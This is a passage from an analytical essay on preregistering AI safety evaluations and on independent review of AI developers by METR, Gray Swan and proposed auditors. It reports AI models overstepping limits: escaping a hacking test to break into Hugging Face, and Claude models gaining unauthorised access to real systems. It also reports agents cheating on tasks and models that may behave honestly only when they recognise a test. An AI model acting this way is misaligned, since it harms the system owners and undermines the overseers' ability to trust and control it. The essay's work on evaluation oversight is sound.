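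Most of that delay came from running the trial, though, and writing the plan took far less time. A company that gives every model roughly the same tests could register one plan, reuse it and log any changes before each new model was ready. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute says it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations. They also think their full protocol is unnecessary for routine tests whose measures and decision rules are already settled. For those, a one-page table of tests, conditions and thresholds would probably be enough.

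Red-teaming is harder to plan because its purpose is to find problems that nobody thought of. When OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, probably nobody had listed the most important result as a possible outcome beforehand. A rule that discouraged testers from following up surprises would make testing worse.

Registration doesn't require such a rule. The team can report the surprise, label it as exploratory, and then run a planned test to see how often it happens. It can also register the effort, for example "ten testers, 40 hours each, any method", and promise to report every serious failure the testers find. If they found three, readers would know that those three came from 400 hours of work. Carro and colleagues make the related point that red-teaming should aim to estimate the risk rather than collect as many failures as possible.

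A published plan can also leak into the training data of later models, with effects that depend on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test will look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake, but one that has learned what an honesty test looks like may behave well only when it recognises one, and so look more honest than it is.

A company can publish its test plan without publishing the questions. It could name the skill, the number of questions and the threshold, much as xAI published its 50% limit on dishonesty without revealing how its models would answer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that withholds its test data from models until they are tested.

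If even the outline is sensitive, the company can keep it secret until after testing and still prove that it hasn't changed. Standard software can turn a document into a short string of characters, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a word. The company publishes the hash before testing and the document afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. But a company could publish hashes of ten plans with ten different thresholds, then release only the plan that suits the result. The registry would therefore have to show how many hashes the company had published and require it to release all the plans eventually.

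Thresholds can also be wrong, as Anthropic found with its rule-out tests. A registered plan still allows developers to deviate from it if they explain why, and Reed and colleagues' proposal to publish examples of worrying results, without being bound by them, is even less strict. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including those they use to predict what future models will do. Critics can then challenge a threshold's assumptions before the test, for example that a model can't help in a laboratory if it can't answer textbook questions.

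Researchers can also plan some changes in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to using harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. Anthropic could similarly have named a replacement for its data-file task before Opus 4 made the task useless.

But AI testers can't copy every safeguard from the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues made their late change while blinded, whereas a company usually sees its model's score as soon as the test ends. The company could recover some of this protection by having people grade a mix of answers from old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one.

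The most difficult problem is that a company can run the test first and register it afterwards. It can run a benchmark overnight on a model that the public doesn't know exists, whereas nobody could secretly put 153 people through eight weeks of laboratory work. Vaccaro proposes that researchers confirm they haven't started testing and disclose their pilot tests. A company could still lie, but a leaked log could expose it. Filing the plan for the next model when the current one comes out would help, though large companies often have a stronger model running internally by then. A time stamp is therefore weaker evidence of advance planning for an AI test than for a clinical trial.

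### What the official guidance and Anthropic recommend

Governments advise evaluators to plan tests in advance, but they ask for little that outsiders could check. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, evaluators following the draft first define their objectives and choose benchmarks, then run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. The guide is voluntary, and the announcement doesn't mention preregistration.

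The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, Britain, Japan and the European Union, went further in July. The glossary of its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls preregistration best practice and defines it as reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before getting access to the model. That is a demanding standard for planning, but evaluators could meet it with internal documents they never share. It is closer to prespecification than to preregistration, as those terms are defined for clinical trials.

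The network also wants evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt or setting, including the ones they discard. It says they should improve their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another set they haven't looked at. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test.

This prevents a team from tuning its prompts until they fit the test questions, but it makes the final score less precise. On a 100-question test, a final set of 25 would leave a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points for a model that gets half of them right. It also doesn't prevent a developer that wants a low score from stopping its tuning early, so for dangerous abilities the plan should set a minimum amount of elicitation. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming or trials with human participants, which include some of the most informative safety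 tests.

Canada's industry department, ISED, is a member of the network. Its separate paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators state the purpose, methods, uncertainty and any conflicts of interest, but withhold a large share of the test questions to keep them out of training data. It doesn't recommend a registered plan, and it warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage companies to game them.

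Anthropic published its own advice on 13 November 2026. Ryan reports three priorities in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: deciding what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. The company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It also wants developers to document their test settings so others can reproduce the results.

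The definition of failure, including the length of the test conversation, has to be set before testing. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation. If 5% of a model's replies were inappropriate, each independently of the others, the model would fail 23% of five-reply conversations and 40% of ten-reply ones. A developer that chose the length after seeing both figures could report 23% instead of 40% without changing the model.

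Deciding what to measure is a smaller commitment than fixing the test and the threshold. Neither news report mentions a public plan or a promise to publish every result. Anthropic's policy hasn't relied on prespecified evaluations since 2024, and its tests are still changing. Ryan reports that Anthropic has paused many tests that give models internet access, after incidents of its own. The pause is a sensible precaution, and a registered plan would let readers see which tests it covers.

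## Outside reviewers who can see unpublished results

A public registry can't show whether a company secretly ran a test before filing its plan, and a checklist can't show which results the company left out. Someone with access to the company's internal records could check both. The FDA could do this for antidepressants because drug companies had to submit their results. AI developers decide whether to give outside reviewers access, and they usually limit what the reviewers can examine and publish.

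How much a review can repair therefore depends on who chose the questions, who saw the raw results, who could redact the findings and who decided to publish them. The answers differ a lot between two reviews by METR and a set of public tests by Gray Swan, a security startup:

| | METR on OpenAI's gpt-oss, October 2025 | METR on Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Gray Swan's tests, December 2026 |
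|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions? | OpenAI set the scope | Anthropic wrote the argument that METR assessed | Gray Swan |
| What did the reviewers see? | A draft paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a different model | Anthropic's internal report only | All of their own results, but no company records |
| Who could redact? | OpenAI | Anthropic | No developer |
| Who decided to publish? | METR, with OpenAI's approval | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Gray Swan |

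### What METR could check at OpenAI

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. METR reviewed the method.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would improve elicitation or add tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 working days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. For gpt-oss-120b, METR says it worked from the published paper and OpenAI's account of its changes.

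METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. METR counted eight of the 17 as implemented. OpenAI counted nine, perhaps because it included the partly addressed one. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six that asked for more tests.

Some of the changes clearly improved the results. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, because by its count o3 had beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests but not on this one. A later model's score on ProtocolQA could therefore determine whether it counted as High. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overstated performance, corrected it and reran all the models. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors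 to the fine-tuning data, which made for a more serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability. METR could get OpenAI to fix some problems before OpenAI published, whereas the COMPare team could only point out problems in finished papers.

OpenAI only partly addressed the urgent recommendation to state clear criteria for rating a model High. It first replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them. METR therefore couldn't verify that the thresholds existed before the results, even though it was already working under a nondisclosure agreement. The thresholds may have been prespecified, but they don't count as preregistered by the standards of clinical trials.

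As a compromise, METR suggested that companies that often need to update their thresholds could share each new version with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses it.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, and it required one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one while discussing OpenAI's response on thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential. The differences may have been trivial, since researchers often revise drafts, and METR says the edit didn't change its conclusions. But METR couldn't tell readers what had changed, and they know it compared the two versions only because it disclosed the edit.

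### Anthropic's risk report with the withheld examples

A year later, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

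Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

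Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued both that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. The difference in reasoning matters for the next model, because good safeguards might also contain a more capable successor, but a model that is safe because it is weak gives no reassurance about a stronger one. Readers who saw only that Anthropic and METR both rated the risk "low" would miss this difference.

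The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Because of these examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is rare direct evidence about selective disclosure. An outsider who notices a gap in a report usually can't tell whether the missing material would change anything. Jurkovic and colleagues saw both the public evidence and some of the withheld evidence about the same safeguards, and the withheld evidence was less reassuring. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in it was true.

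This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since a detailed example of failed monitoring could help an attacker or teach a future model what to avoid. But whatever the motive, a policy of withholding security weaknesses will mostly remove bad news. Without describing the withheld examples, the company could correct for this by telling readers whether they make its safeguards look better or worse.

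METR reported a judgement rather than a measurement, so readers don't know how much weaker the monitoring looked. METR also saw only what Anthropic had put in the internal report, so it couldn't have noticed a result that Anthropic left out of both versions. Anthropic could have blocked METR's criticism but didn't, which counts in its favour.

### More access and more redactions

METR had much better access for a study it published two weeks later. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, mostly because of help from AI.

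But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

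Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

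The argument about a roadmap is serious, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the model, although it doesn't replace seeing the evidence. One sceptic of rapid AI acceleration complained that the report "is missing too much".

Access to unpublished results also can't make a vague threshold precise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had far more data than any reader of a system card and still couldn't say whether they had crossed it. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers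 were uncertain too.

Reviewers can sometimes get a company to improve its report. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It published both reviews, each with an appendix on how the two differ, so readers can compare its assessments. OpenAI's confidentiality rule had prevented that kind of comparison in the gpt-oss review.

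METR has also checked what Anthropic's redactions hide. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted versions of its draft. For the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public version omits and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Even preparing for a review can reveal missing results. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Its staff had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an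 early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Opus 4.6 had been on sale for six months by then. Anthropic didn't know about the incident, so it couldn't have reported it in the model's system card. Some omissions are therefore honest mistakes, and a reviewer who asks for the complete records can find them without suspecting anyone of hiding anything.

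### Tests that need no permission

Gray Swan runs its own tests and publishes the results, so it does not need permission. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes 25 scenarios that measure how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

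No developer could drop a bad result from this list or change the measure after seeing its score. The results also show that it is risky to judge one model by another's score, even when the same company made both, since Google made the model that scored 8.0% and the one that scored 62.8%.

The small differences deserve less weight because they could depend on the choice of a single scenario. If each of the 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. One scenario could therefore account for the gap between the two best models, but not for the gap between them and the two worst. Gray Swan chooses the scenarios, and even an independent tester can select them after seeing the results. A dated plan would help here too, as would a list of any developers who are Gray Swan's customers.

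A tester without internal access can't see results that a company left out, and can only produce new ones on models it can use. That excludes GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after it failed alignment tests, stronger models that companies use only internally, and the versions without safeguards that companies use to measure dangerous abilities. An outsider also can't inspect a company's monitoring or find out how many set-ups the company tried before choosing the one it reported.

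### Proposals for auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. They propose that independent auditors use confidential records to verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

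They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mostly assess a particular system | A baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
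| 3 | Auditors take fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and pilots |

The scale helps readers interpret a reassuring audit. METR's review of the misalignment section relied entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote, so the review seems to belong near the bottom of the scale. At level 2, auditors would probably catch many careless omissions and one-sided summaries. Only a level 4 audit would rule out the possibility that a company deliberately hid a test, and nobody can yet carry one out.

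Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, whereas METR had to work within OpenAI's scope. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Companies could also publish a redacted summary, as long as their boards, and in some cases regulators, got the full report. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it stops being valid, because a model can change within days.

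Auditors also need checking, since a company could look for the most lenient one. The proposals include standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and alternatives to having the audited company pay. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as already happens with American accounting firms. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR or Apollo Research, which evaluate models for developers. They know the practical difficulties, but their organisations could also benefit if auditing became standard.

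### What the companies pledged in September 2026

In September 2026, the leading companies publicly supported outside review. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Late that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no details on how the evaluations should work.

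Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

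Anthropic published more specific terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some details, but they can challenge the redactions publicly.
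- Those in the third have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee.

Six METR staff are in the third tier. They have desks and company computers at Anthropic, but can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk. These are much better terms than METR had for its review of the misalignment section.

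SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first tier. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards, and it is reasonable to be careful with a new partner and a dangerous subject. But for now, SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish in the area where outsiders are least able to run their own tests.

### The evaluators' own conflicts of interest

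Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR does well on financial independence. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that it lives on donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations. But it needs the access to models and free use of them that AI companies provide, both for its evaluations and for its research and engineering.

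Outside reviewers can also have personal ties to AI companies. Mother Jones mentions that a METR researcher is married to a member of OpenAI's board. That doesn't mean her work is biased, but AI evaluators don't yet have common rules about such ties, while financial auditors must follow strict ones.

Access creates the most difficult conflict, because an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators ask for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

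METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, described investigating the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days at the company but stayed for six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted confidential details from their report. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

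They acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their concern was sensible, because a report that ended such invitations would leave the public knowing less. But it means a developer can influence a report without using its power to redact. A right to publish doesn't remove that pressure if the developer can still refuse the next visit. FDA reviewers don't face it in the same way, because a drug company has to send them its trial results however critical their last review was.
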